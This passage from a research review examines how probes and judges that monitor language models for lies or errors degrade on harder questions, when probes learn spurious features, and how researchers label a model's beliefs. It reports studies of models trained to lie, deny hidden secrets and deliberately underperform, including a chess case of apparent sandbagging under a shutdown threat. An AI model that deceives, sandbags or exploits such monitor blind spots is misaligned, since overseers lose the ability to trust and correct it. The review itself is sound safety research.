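Part of the apparent conflict also comes from how the studies compared directions. An ordinary cosine gives full weight to thousands of dimensions along which the activations barely vary. Ying and colleagues weighted the dimensions by how much the test data varied along them, which makes their measure nearly the same as r. It explained 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC, against 56% for the ordinary cosine. It can't predict performance on unlabelled questions, though, because computing it requires a probe trained on labelled questions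 from the target domain.

A change in the honesty direction makes a monitor less accurate on harder questions only if those questions come from a different kind of task. In a test that goes from trivia to competition mathematics, accuracy would drop wherever the dataset changes, and a fitted curve would make those drops look like a gradual decline. Comparing easy and hard questions within one dataset helps separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of changing tasks. The direction can also change when developers train the model further. For Llama 70B, probes trained on factual and other ordinary statements scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base model and 0.62 in the chat version, so a curve measured on one version may not hold for the next.

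### The probe learned a feature that matches truth only on easy items

When another property always agrees with truth in the training data, a probe may learn that property instead. Jayabahu built a game to show how serious this problem can be. In the game, a model is supposed to report a secret value, 0 or 1, truthfully to an ally and report the opposite to a rival. With allies, the true value and the answer the game prescribes are identical, so a probe trained on those cases to detect truth could equally have learned to detect the prescribed answer. With rivals, the two are always opposite, so the probe's AUROC for truth and its AUROC for the prescribed answer must add up to 1.

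Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B with rewards until it lied to rivals every time. At the final layer, a probe trained on ally cases had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth in rival cases, while a probe trained on both kinds of case scored 1.000 on the same activations. The second probe was trained on about twice as many examples, including labelled lies. The prompt also stated the secret value, so the probe may have been reading a retained copy of the prompt. But the near-zero score clearly did not mean the information was gone.

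Good results on the training distribution don't protect against this. In a version with Llama 3.1 8B, Jayabahu compared a probe retrained for one prompt with a probe carried over from another. Both were 100% accurate on new ally cases, but on the same rival cases the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the carried-over probe scored 0.986. An evaluator with only ally cases would have had no reason to prefer either one.

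A probe that works on easy questions could be tracking either what is true or what people would judge true, as Christiano and colleagues' human simulator does. If it tracks human judgement, it would be only as accurate as people are on harder questions, around 50% where they guess and perhaps 30% where a misconception is common. Mallen and colleagues studied a related ambiguity by training models to make systematic errors.

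### Monitors that fall below chance

Several of these probes did worse than guessing, which missing information alone can't explain. Ying and colleagues found another case when they prompted a model to pretend to be a dishonest person. They labelled true statements as lies, because the user in that setting expects falsehoods. A probe trained on this data had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements. In the early layers of the Llama model that Poulis and colleagues tested, the F0 probe was nearly perfect on plain statements but had an AUROC close to 0 on negated ones, because it tracked a mixture of truth and the presence of "not".

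Under the normal model, an AUROC of 0.28 corresponds to a separation of −0.82, and with the threshold halfway between the averages the probe would be right 34% of the time. An accuracy curve with a floor of 0.5 could show no less than 50%, so an operator relying on it might ignore the verdicts as no better than chance, when they would be wrong about two times in three.

A probe's AUROC can also fall below chance when the probe is trained on an easier version of a task and tested on a harder one. Jayabahu trained probes on stated values and tested them on values the model had to infer. In one model, their AUROC fell as low as 0.282. Probes trained on the inferred values reached 1.000 in that model, so the signal was present, but r was negative for the probes trained on stated values.

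The regression on scores used earlier to estimate the cut-off can describe such cases because its separation, α − βb, can fall below zero. If the whole interval for a difficulty band lies below an AUROC of 0.5, an evaluator should suspect a misleading feature before concluding that the model lacks the knowledge. Reversing the scores would turn an AUROC of 0.28 into 0.72, but the evaluator would need labels for that band to know to reverse them.

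Average accuracy can completely hide a reversal in the probe's signal. Suppose half the items in a band are affirmative and half are negated. If the probe is right on 90% of the affirmative items and 10% of the negated ones, its overall accuracy is 50%, which makes it look as if it has no signal. In fact, its signal is strong on both kinds of sentence but reversed on the negated ones. Separate fits for the two kinds expose the reversal only if the evaluator has labels and has thought to divide the items that way.

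## Experiments that train on easy questions and test on hard ones

Researchers imitate questions that no one can label by taking hard questions with known answers and using those answers only to score the monitor, not to train it. Later studies follow the design that Mallen and colleagues used in their 2023 study of "quirky" language models, but differ from one another in which labels the monitor could learn from. This difference explains much of why some report a steep loss of accuracy and others hardly any.

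### The quirky models

Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned eight language models, all small by current standards (410 million to 12 billion parameters), on each of 12 datasets, producing 96 "quirky" models. Each quirky model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make one systematic mistake when it contained "Bob". On addition problems with "Bob" in the prompt, the model raises the first digit of the true sum by one, so it accepts 21 + 32 = 63 and rejects 21 + 32 = 53. On geography questions, it places a city in the northern hemisphere if the city lies east of Greenwich.

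The main test trained a probe on the easiest quarter of a dataset in Alice's prompts and applied it to the hardest quarter in Bob's. The questions therefore got harder at the same time as the model's answers stopped being truthful. Difficulty was measured by the size of a number in arithmetic, the population of a city in geography, and, for three language datasets, how poorly a family of small models predicted the answer.

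To compare datasets, Mallen and colleagues calculated

gap recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained with true labels in Alice's prompts, which shows how well the hard answers can be read from the models' activations. The floor is the AUROC of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers but scored against the truth. Averaged over models and datasets, the floor was 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87. The best probe reached 0.79, recovering 75% of the gap. It was a logistic probe that used activations from two versions of each question, one with each possible answer attached. Simpler probes that used only activations from the end of the question recovered 60% to 69%.

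The best probe recovered 89% of the gap when its training and test questions covered all difficulties. So moving from truthful to untruthful prompts lowered recovery by about 11 percentage points, and moving from easy to hard questions lowered it by about 14 more.

The average hides large differences between datasets. The last column of the table is calculated from the other three.

| Dataset | Floor | Ceiling | Gap recovered by the best probe | Implied AUROC |
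|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of product reviews | 0.69 | 0.99 | 92% | 0.97 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.53 | 0.87 | 92% | 0.84 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.65 | 0.97 | 86% | 0.93 |
| Squaring | 0.26 | 0.82 | 75% | 0.68 |
| Addition modulo 113 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 73% | 0.57 |
| Subtraction | 0.37 | 0.90 | 49% | 0.63 |

A probe can recover much of the gap and still be a poor monitor. On addition modulo 113, the probe recovered 73% of the gap, but its AUROC was only 0.57 because the models could barely answer the questions. On subtraction, the models answered well, but the probe missed about half of the gap. The lowest usable figure was 40%, on school science questions. On state capitals and book authors, the floor and ceiling are nearly equal, so the recovered shares of −103% and −276% are mostly noise. The 92% for hemispheres is weak evidence about difficulty, because a city's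 population did not predict how well the models did.

Probes trained without labels did much worse. The label-free method of Burns, Ye and colleagues and a related method each recovered 54% of the gap when fitted on easy questions. Such methods are attractive because they can also learn from hard questions, for which no labels exist, but the recovered shares fell to 15% and 36% when Mallen and colleagues fitted them on all the questions. One advantage of label-free probes was that their AUROC on easy questions predicted their AUROC on hard questions well in Bob's prompts, while supervised probes with equally good easy scores varied widely on the hard questions.

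Some of that variation depended on which layer the probe used. Probes in the middle layers tended to give the correct answer regardless of the model's output, but probes in later layers sometimes gave Bob's answer. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer where a probe's margin over chance, measured on data like its training data, was at least 95% of the best layer's margin. An evaluator with labels for only easy questions could apply the same rule.

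They also built a detector that needs no examples of wrong answers. It records the probes' outputs at every layer on Alice's easy questions, fits a normal distribution to them, and flags anything far from the centre. The best version separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. It did worse on the datasets where the models had hardly learned to answer differently for Bob, which suggests that it partly detected the change in behaviour and not only the name "Bob".

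In this experiment, Alice's easy answers were true because the model had learned to give true answers. Mallen and colleagues point out that a model might instead always follow some other rule that agrees with the truth on every question people can check. The experiment leaves out this important case, known as the human simulator problem, so a probe that passed their test could still fail on it.

### From number comparisons to school mathematics

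In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a much larger jump in difficulty. They trained a probe on statements that one number is larger than another and used it to judge worked solutions to school word problems from GSM8K. They compared it with label-free probes, prompts that ask the model directly, and combinations of these.

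Probes trained on number comparisons can work on unrelated statements. *How High Is 0.6?* reports that published probes trained on both "larger than" and "smaller than" statements were 97% accurate on Spanish–English translations, where a classifier given only the wording scored 49%. Training on "larger than" alone is risky, because those statements are true exactly when the bigger number comes first, and a probe may learn that order instead of truth. A probe trained this way on a 13-billion-parameter model was 7% accurate on "smaller than" statements, and one on a 70-billion-parameter model was 55% accurate. Canavan and colleagues used "larger than" alone, though adding other simple datasets gave similar results in their early tests.

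They argue that standard benchmarks overstate how well all these methods work, and they built datasets with three problems likely to arise in real oversight. One is a cue that stands out more than truth does. Each GSM8K problem came with a correct and an incorrect solution, and the prompt said that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually reduced accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. On political claims that fact-checkers had rated, the results of every method except one kind of ensemble matched the speaker's political leaning better than the truth of the claim, even when the prompt asked about truth.

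Unbalanced training data is another problem. In a test on computer command sequences, when 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, no method that learned from them had an AUROC above 0.75 at separating safe sequences from malicious ones. The number-comparison probe didn't use these examples, so the imbalance couldn't affect it. Its AUROC was 0.87 on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters but only 0.67 on one with 8 billion. A label-free probe with balanced data scored higher on the smaller model, at 0.75.

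For the third problem, Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics with political value judgements, which have no factual answer and should therefore get middling scores from a good monitor. They pooled the scores for the two kinds of claim with equal weight and calculated how much of the total variance came from mathematics. This share is about 50% if the monitor is equally confident about both kinds, and much higher if it gives every political claim the same neutral score. Some methods separated correct from incorrect solutions with an AUROC above 0.8, but the share stayed below 60% for every method that lacked labels for these data. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a shorter account of the study, adds that one prompting method marked all the politically liberal answers as correct.

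The overconfidence suggests that a monitor's scores may not move towards the middle when a question is too hard for it. Value judgements are an extreme case, however, and hard factual questions may behave differently. Some methods also did badly because they learned to tell mathematics from politics.

No method did reliably well on any of the three problems, including the combined methods that Canavan and colleagues designed for them. They warn that an operator without labels would not notice such failures. Their results may even slightly overstate the methods' accuracy, because they chose the layer to probe by how well a label-free method did on the unmodified GSM8K data. But the study can't show how accuracy changes with difficulty. Going from "61 is larger than 54" to a worked solution changes the subject, format and length as well as the difficulty, and the study tests nothing in between.

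### A nearly flat result on competition mathematics

In *Auditing the Judge*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) report results that seem to contradict the idea that monitors get worse on harder questions. They had three open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters solve problems and then judge their own solutions. A probe read the model's activations just before the verdict and predicted whether the solution was correct.

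They split the test problems of MATH, a set of competition problems, by its five official difficulty levels. With three models, this gave 15 groups of 419 to 1,298 solutions. The share of wrong solutions ranged from 3.7% to 74.8%, so the levels differed greatly in difficulty for the models too. The probe's AUROC stayed between 0.810 and 0.936 and was higher than that of the model's own verdict in all 15 groups, including those at the hardest level.

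Because these figures are separate for each level, the probe can't have produced them just by detecting which levels are hard. A single AUROC for the whole dataset could be inflated that way. On solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) predicted whether an attempt was correct using only the success rate of other attempts at the same problem, and reached an AUROC of 0.873.

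But Gulati and Wunder trained their probe on the official MATH training set and held no difficulty level out. This set covers all five levels, which is why *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026) could train language models on levels 1 to 3 in one run and levels 1 to 5 in another. The probe therefore learned from thousands of labelled solutions, including some to problems as hard as those in the test. The result shows that activations still contain a strong signal of correctness on problems the models often get wrong, but it doesn't show that a probe trained on level 1 would find that signal at level 5.

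The curve may also be less flat than it looks. Gulati and Wunder give no confidence intervals for the levels and call the analysis descriptive. A group of 419 solutions with an error rate of 3.7% would contain about 16 wrong ones. An AUROC of 0.87 estimated from so few has a 95% confidence interval of roughly ±0.11, which is wider than the whole range of results.

### Easy-to-hard transfer on the same models

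Gulati and Wunder also trained probes on GSM8K and tested them on MATH, which is much closer to the situation an overseer faces. For comparison, they trained a detector on seven features of the solution's text, such as its length and number of digits. The table gives AUROC.

| Model | Probe trained and tested on GSM8K | Probe trained on GSM8K, tested on MATH | Probe trained and tested on MATH | Text features, trained on GSM8K, tested on MATH |
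|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.879 | 0.808 | 0.914 | 0.801 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.858 | 0.763 | 0.888 | 0.772 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.813 | 0.595 | 0.865 | 0.771 |

The signal was at least as strong on MATH as on GSM8K, but probes trained on GSM8K missed much of it. When the results are converted to separations with the normal model, these probes achieved 64%, 59% and 22% of the separation achieved by probes trained on MATH. For two of the three models, counting characters and digits worked better than reading the activations.

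Difficulty may not be the only cause of the drop, because Gulati and Wunder also ran the models at lower numerical precision on MATH and allowed longer replies. Transfer from MATH to GSM8K provides a partial check, since it involves the same changes in reverse. Probes trained on MATH and tested on GSM8K scored only 0.04 to 0.07 below probes trained on GSM8K, compared with a gap of 0.11 to 0.27 when moving from the easier GSM8K to MATH. The asymmetry suggests that difficulty matters, but probes trained on GSM8K also had fewer errors to learn from, because the models made about 370 to 800 errors on its training problems and 1,300 to 2,100 on those from MATH.

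An earlier study, *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), used the same two datasets and a third from AIME, a contest for strong high-school students. It tested models that write long chains of reasoning, and probed their activations at each point where they reached a possible answer. One of these models is a version of Llama 3.1 8B with extra training on such reasoning.

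| | GSM8K | MATH | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, probe trained on GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| AUROC, probe trained on the test's own dataset | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Calibration error, probe trained on GSM8K | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.25 |

Calibration error is the average gap between the probe's predicted probability and the share of answers that are correct. It was five times as large on AIME as on GSM8K, although the probe still ranked answers moderately well. An operator who read a score of 0.9 as a 90% chance of being right would be badly misled on AIME.

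AUROC falls at each step, which looks like a gradual decline with difficulty. A probe trained on logic puzzles doesn't fit this explanation. It scored 0.81 on AIME, higher than the probes trained on GSM8K (0.69) and MATH (0.76), even though logic puzzles are a different subject. The puzzles may resemble contest problems in some way that affects the probe more than topic does, such as how long the model reasons or how often it answers incorrectly.

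The loss from training a probe on GSM8K and testing it on MATH also differs between the two studies. On models built from Llama 3.1 8B, the transferred probe scored 0.27 below a probe trained on MATH in one study and 0.04 below in the other. The datasets are the same, so the discrepancy must come from differences in the model's further training, the activations the probe reads, or the test conditions. An accuracy curve measured for one monitor may therefore not hold for another, even on the same questions.

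### Which curve each experiment supports

These results are easier to compare when grouped by whether the probe was trained on labeled questions of the same difficulty as the test questions.

| Experiment | Levels of difficulty | Labels at the tested difficulty? | Result | Curve it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gulati and Wunder, within MATH | 5 | Yes | AUROC between 0.81 and 0.94 | Plateau |
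| Gulati and Wunder, GSM8K to MATH | 2 | No | Falls by 0.07 to 0.22 | A decline of unknown shape |
| Mallen and colleagues | 2 | No | 75% of the gap recovered on hard questions | A decline of unknown shape |
| Zhang, Chen and colleagues | 3 | No | 0.82, 0.80, 0.69 | Gradual decline |

On Poulis and colleagues' counting tasks, AUROC fell suddenly, from almost perfect on two-city lists to 0.57 on five-city lists, while on their arithmetic tasks it fell with each added operation. Canavan and colleagues' study isn't in the table because it has no scale of difficulty.

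The plateau and the declines are compatible. Within MATH, the probe was trained on labeled questions from every difficulty level, so its AUROC shows how much signal the activations contain. In the other experiments, the probe was trained only on easier questions, so the result also depends on how much of that signal the probe fails to detect.

The plateau also shows a limit of the chance-floor formula. An AUROC of 0.87 corresponds to about 79% accuracy on a balanced test. In the formula, accuracy can stay near 79% over a wide range of difficulty only if the discrimination *a* is close to zero. A more natural description is that the probe makes some mistakes unrelated to difficulty, which test designers sometimes represent with a fourth parameter, an upper limit on accuracy below 100%.

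Measuring a monitor at only two levels of difficulty isn't enough to determine how its performance curve is shaped. Suppose a monitor has an AUROC of 0.95 on the easiest quarter of a dataset and 0.79 on the hardest, which correspond to separations of 2.33 and 1.14. At least three curves fit both measurements exactly but give different results for questions that are harder again by the same amount. AUROC will be 0.49 if separation falls in a straight line, 0.65 if it falls by the same proportion each time, and 0.79 if it has already reached a plateau.

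Kordi and colleagues studied transfer between difficulty levels by fine-tuning whole language models, not by training probes. They divided each dataset into tenths by difficulty, trained a model on one tenth, and tested it on the others. On MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions, models trained on the easiest tenth improved on nearby tenths but got rapidly worse from the sixth onwards. In several datasets, a large enough gap between training and test difficulty left the model less accurate than it had been before fine-tuning. They argue that earlier studies overestimated transfer from easy to hard questions partly because those studies used only two or three difficulty levels. One such study, by Hase, Bansal and colleagues, found that training on easy data works almost as well on hard questions as training on hard data.

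Researchers could run a similar test on probes with MATH by training one probe on levels 1 and 2 and testing it on levels 3, 4 and 5. At each level, they would compare it with a probe trained on that level, keeping the model's precision and reply length fixed. With 1,000 solutions at a level, 300 of them wrong, an AUROC of 0.85 would have a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.03. That is narrow enough to distinguish an AUROC that stays level from one that drops as much as Gulati and Wunder found between GSM8K and MATH.

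## Telling a lie from an honest mistake on a hard question

Scoring a probe that predicts correctness, like Gulati and Wunder's, requires only an answer key, but scoring a monitor meant to catch lies also requires labels for what the model believed. These extra labels are hardly needed on easy questions, because a capable model that calls Lyon the capital of France almost certainly knows that the capital is Paris. But a false answer to a hard question may be a lie, an honest mistake, or a guess.

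Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) give an example with a chess puzzle in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog. When the prompt only described the model as a strong player, the model found the queen move that leads to mate in two. When the prompt included a threat to shut the model down if its rating rose too high, the model played a bishop move instead. This looks like deliberate underperformance, but a weak player could also find the mate on one attempt and miss it on another.

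A model can know the relevant facts and still give a wrong answer without lying. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) had models choose between two candidates in questions about scientists, and separately tested whether they knew the fact that ruled out the wrong candidate and the fact that fitted the right one. In 61% of the cases where one version of Claude chose wrongly, it had answered both factual questions correctly but failed to use that knowledge when choosing.

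### A perfect detector that appears to fail

Honest mistakes become more common as questions get harder for the model, so a researcher who labels every false answer a lie will mislabel more answers. In a hypothetical test, a model gives 1,000 answers at each of three levels of difficulty. At every level, 200 answers are lies, all of them false, and the other 800 are honest, though some are wrong. A perfect lie detector scores every lie above every honest answer, including the mistaken ones.

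| Level | Honest mistakes | Answers labelled as lies | Share of those that are lies | Measured AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20 | 220 | 91% | 0.95 |
| Medium | 200 | 400 | 50% | 0.75 |
| Hard | 600 | 800 | 25% | 0.63 |

The last column follows from a result in Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2019), *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels*. If a share π of the answers labelled as lies are lies, and a share π′ of those labelled honest are also lies, then

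measured AUROC = 0.5 + (π − π′)(true AUROC − 0.5).

In the example, π′ is 0 and the true AUROC is 1. Under the normal model of scores, the detector's separation would seem to fall from 2.4 to 0.45, and an evaluator would wrongly conclude that the detector has a cut-off difficulty.

Choosing a monitor by its score on the same labels would favour the wrong one. A monitor that flagged every false answer, whether or not it was a lie, would have a measured AUROC of 1 at all three levels, even though it would wrongly flag 600 honest answers at the hard level.

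The formula assumes that a detector scores honest mistakes the same way as other honest answers. If that holds, mislabelling shrinks any two detectors' margins over chance by the same factor within a level, so it doesn't change which one looks better. Comparisons between levels are unsafe because the factor changes. An evaluator who knew π and π′ could correct for the shrinkage, but Charoenphakdee and colleagues point out that nobody can work out these shares from the mislabelled data alone without restrictive assumptions, so the evaluator needs separate evidence of what the model believed.

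Answer keys also become less reliable on specialist questions. Cooney and colleagues checked part of Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest answers from language models. In that part, a user asks a question about hazardous science and says that a correct answer will help build a weapon. The questions came from an existing dataset in which about a third of the answer keys may be faulty. A second model disputed the key for 34% of the answers labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest. If every disputed label were wrong, a perfect detector would have a measured AUROC of about 0.77. That is a worst case, because a model may believe the key's wrong answer and still lie by giving a different one under pressure.

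### How researchers check beliefs

The usual check is to ask the same question when the model has no reason to lie. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes a Liars' Bench setting in which an answer counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and answers incorrectly about a statement it otherwise gets right.

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, used a more thorough version of this check. They wrote 1,500 scenarios that put pressure on a model to misstate a fact, such as a request to write a misleading press statement. They then asked about each fact three times without pressure, and added two indirect questions when the question had a yes-or-no answer. If the neutral answers disagreed, they recorded the model as having "no belief" and did not count its answer under pressure as a lie. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing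 power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

Repeated sampling is necessary because a guess can be right by luck. The table shows how often a question would pass a check that requires the model to be right every time.

| Chance of being right on each attempt | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 80% | 33% | 11% |
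| 95% | 95% | 77% | 60% |

If a model is asked a question only once, half of its coin-flip guesses will pass as beliefs, and half of those will change under pressure by chance. Hopkins and colleagues ran into this problem when they collected about 200,000 labelled answers from eight families of models in 12 settings. At first they inferred some lies from changed answers, but many of the changes in their sycophancy tests turned out to be random. When GPT-5 reviewed the labels with full information about each case, it changed about 25% of them overall, and 46% in a setting that tested whether a model favours text presented as its own. GPT-5's labels are imperfect too. They matched a human annotator's on 60% to 100% of the examples, depending on the setting, and the annotator had labelled at most ten per setting.

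von Klinski and colleagues sampled five neutral answers to each question and dropped questions that the model got wrong. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, sampled ten answers to multiple-choice questions and kept a question only if all ten gave the same letter. They did not require the letter to be correct, so their test can include hard questions on which the model is confidently mistaken. But consistency isn't proof of belief. A model that always picks option A when it is unsure would also pass, unless the researchers shuffled the options.

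Researchers can also look for a belief in the reasoning that some models write before they answer. Cooney and colleagues trained models to hold a secret, such as that the user is a woman, and to deny it when asked. One model translating "I went to the bakery" into French reasoned that the user was female and chose the feminine "allée". When asked directly about the user's gender, it reasoned that it knew and then denied knowing. The researchers kept only denials where the model's reasoning showed the belief.

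The training examples for these models included written reasoning, so the models' own reasoning could have been memorised. Cooney and colleagues therefore tested whether the belief affected answers to new kinds of question. Their gender models' answers followed the trained belief in 60% of cases for one base model and 78% for the other. Models trained to do badly at mathematics mentioned underperforming in their reasoning for 94% of new problems, including ones disguised as interview puzzles.

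### Whether the labels can be settled

Smith and colleagues doubt that such checks can settle what a model believes. People explain behaviour in terms of beliefs and goals. They can often assume an animal's goal, such as food or safety, and infer its belief from what it does. With a language model, both the goal and the belief are uncertain, so several explanations may fit the same answers equally well.

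A false answer may not be a lie. A model trained to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice may have learned a reflex response to the name, without any view about what Alice will believe. A model may also be playing a role. Given a MASK scenario about a guard who hides a security breach from the president, Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach but also described its own posture and steady voice, as if writing fiction. A prompt can also change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. The answer "I am Qwen" contradicts what Gemini says elsewhere, but it may be sincere in that conversation.

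The weapon questions in Liars' Bench show that a label can mislead even when the contradiction is clear. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter, as expected, but then told the user that this was "a deliberate attempt to disrupt your stated goal". A model trying to deceive the user would be unlikely to say so. Smith and colleagues suggest that the wrong letter was an attempt to refuse while still following the instruction to reply with a single letter.

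Researchers who build these tests mostly respond by narrowing what they claim to detect. Hollinsworth and colleagues try to detect only statements that the model believes are false, not intent. Von Klinski and colleagues define a lie as a contradiction of what the model says in its default role as an assistant, even if it is playing someone else, because the user receives the same falsehood either way. A monitor can look good or bad depending on the definition. In one test by von Klinski and colleagues, true and false answers both followed a prompt to play a character such as a flat-earther, and a probe developed by Cooney and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.33. If the answers had been labeled according to the character's beliefs instead, the same scores would have given an AUROC of 0.67.

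Narrower definitions work for a monitor that only needs to catch known falsehoods, but they don't answer the objection for strategic deception, and they still require a stable belief. Cooney and colleagues also accept that their method is circular. Proving that a model secretly believes something is itself a form of lie detection, so a test can include only lies that its builders could detect. Such a test leaves out lies that leave no trace in the model's reasoning or other answers, and those may be harder for monitors to catch.

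### Four detectors on prompted and trained lies

Cooney and colleagues tested four lie detectors on 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Their main test, Varied Deception, uses trivia questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt. The model answers each question once under a prompt that encourages honesty and once under a prompt that leads it to lie, for example through pressure or role-play. The test has about 5,000 answers and 64 prompts of each kind.

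One detector is a judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, that reads the model's answer and written reasoning and rates how likely it is that the model lied. The Apollo probe, based on Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' work, is trained on activations recorded while the model states facts under honest or deceptive instructions. The Did-You-Lie probe reads the activations at the model's "yes" or "no" when it is asked whether it lied in its last message. The last detector looks for a pattern in the model's probabilities of "yes" and "no" on 50 unrelated yes-no questions asked after its answer.

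All four detectors generally worked better on more capable models. The rank correlation between balanced accuracy and a general index of capability ranged from 0.41 to 0.71. The Apollo probe scored 0.64 on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 and 0.91 on the much stronger GLM-5.1. But there were large exceptions. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.73 on Kimi K2.6, the most capable model in the study, and 0.82 on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model. The judge's improvement also depends partly on whether a model writes out its reasoning. The judge scored only 0.53 to 0.60 on Llama 3.3 70B and two Gemma 3 models, which don't write out their reasoning.

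They then trained 13 models to lie without being prompted, using seven hidden behaviours and two base models with 27 billion parameters. Besides the gender secrets and the deliberate failures at mathematics, the behaviours included inventing academic citations and flattering users who seemed to work at Anthropic. They asked each model about its own behaviour, which it had learned to deny, and about behaviours it didn't have. The table gives medians, except for the judge's score on prompted lies, where it gives the range for the two base models.

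| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge reading the reasoning | 0.95–0.97 | 0.82 | – | – |
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The judge had an advantage, because the researchers had kept only lies that were visible in the reasoning it read. To find out why the other monitors did worse, they put the gender secret in the prompt of a model that had not been trained on it. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions still scored near chance, so they seem to fail on this kind of lie however it arises. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, which suggests that training the secret into the model caused that probe's decline.

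Better probes have since recovered much of the loss. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested seven of the same trained models and reached a median AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.75 for the Did-You-Lie probe. Their probe is a small neural network that reads six layers and many tokens, trained on 163,016 transcripts. They also used somewhat different questions, so the probe may not account for the whole gain. The probe was much weaker as an alarm. In a version of the test that removed the written reasoning and added one more trained model, its median AUROC was 0.91, but it detected only 40% of lies at a 2% false-positive rate.

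The probe did worst on the model trained to fail at mathematics, with an AUROC of 0.63. This rose to 0.93 when the conversation already contained an example of the model underperforming. Hollinsworth and colleagues take this as evidence that the model did not fully believe it had the habit until it saw an example. That may be right, but the example also gave the probe new evidence in the text. There is no independent record of what the model believed, so the low score could mean that the probe missed lies or that honest mistakes were mislabelled as lies.

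### Larger models and harder questions

Hollinsworth and colleagues' test with ten neutral answers gives cleaner evidence about the effect of model size. After establishing what the model believed, they gave it a hint pointing to a different answer and sampled up to 16 replies, looking for one that followed the hint and one that kept to the belief. Every question in the test therefore has both an honest and a deceptive answer, so a probe can't score well just by recognising hard questions. For Qwen3.5 models with 9 billion parameters or more, their most flexible probe ranked deceptive answers above honest ones almost perfectly. On the smallest models, two types of probe wrongly flagged between 20% and 97% of honest answers at a threshold meant to flag 5%.

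In a separate test, probes looked for sabotage by AI agents, and every probe did far worse on the smallest model in each family than on the larger ones. Hopkins and colleagues found that larger models also tended to do better, though not consistently, when asked directly whether a transcript contained a lie. Qwen3-235B had an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99, while Gemma 3 27B ranged from 0.46 to 0.80. In Hollinsworth and colleagues' test with hints, the larger models' answers about whether they had been influenced were nearly perfect, so reading their activations added little.

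Some apparent gains from scale could come from better labels. In the invented example, if a stronger model made 80 honest mistakes at the medium level instead of 200, the measured AUROC of the same perfect detector would rise from 0.75 to 0.86. Belief checks reduce this effect, but a check that lucky guesses can pass will not remove it.

None of these studies measures how lie detection changes with question difficulty. Varied Deception contains only trivia that the model gets right, so all of its questions are fairly easy for that model. Larger models pass the belief check on more questions, so models of different sizes are tested on different sets. The drop on trained models came from a change in how the lies arose and what they were about, and the questions were not ranked by difficulty.

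A belief check limits how hard questions can be for the model, but the remaining questions can still vary in how hard they are for people. Researchers could take exam questions with human difficulty scores, keep those that the model answers the same way ten times out of ten, and collect an honest and a deceptive answer to each. Comparing AUROC across bands of human difficulty would then show whether lies are harder to detect on questions that people struggle with. They should also report how many questions in each band failed the belief check, because the ones that passed may be unusual.

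A monitor on a more capable host model may have a higher ability θ, in the terms of item response theory. But people tend to give more capable models harder work, which raises the difficulty b of the items the monitor must judge. Its accuracy depends on the margin θ − b. Suppose θ rises by 0.5 with each new generation of the host, while the typical task becomes 0.8 units harder for people. The table uses the earlier accuracy curve, with a discrimination of 1.5 and a chance floor of 0.5.

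| Generation | Ability θ | Difficulty b of current tasks | Accuracy on the original tasks (b = 0) | Accuracy on current tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 91% | 91% |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 95% | 87% |
| 3 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 98% | 82% |
| 4 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 99% | 77% |

A developer who repeated the original test would see the monitor improve with every generation, while its accuracy in use fell. The rates are invented, and if task difficulty rose more slowly, the monitor would improve in use as well. Cooney and colleagues found correlations suggesting that θ rises with capability for prompted lies about trivia, but they tested trained lies on only two closely related base models, too few to show whether θ rises for those lies too.

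## Predicting reliability beyond the hardest labelled question

The projection for later generations of monitors assumed that the accuracy curve keeps its shape as tasks get harder. An evaluator can't check this assumption on tasks that no one can label, where a monitor that has stopped working looks the same as one that still works. Canavan and colleagues call this silent failure. One of their examples is a method for catching AI systems that break the law in ways people would not notice. Nobody can score its verdicts on real cases, so a bad method could stay in use until it fails catastrophically.

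### Two curves that agree where labels exist

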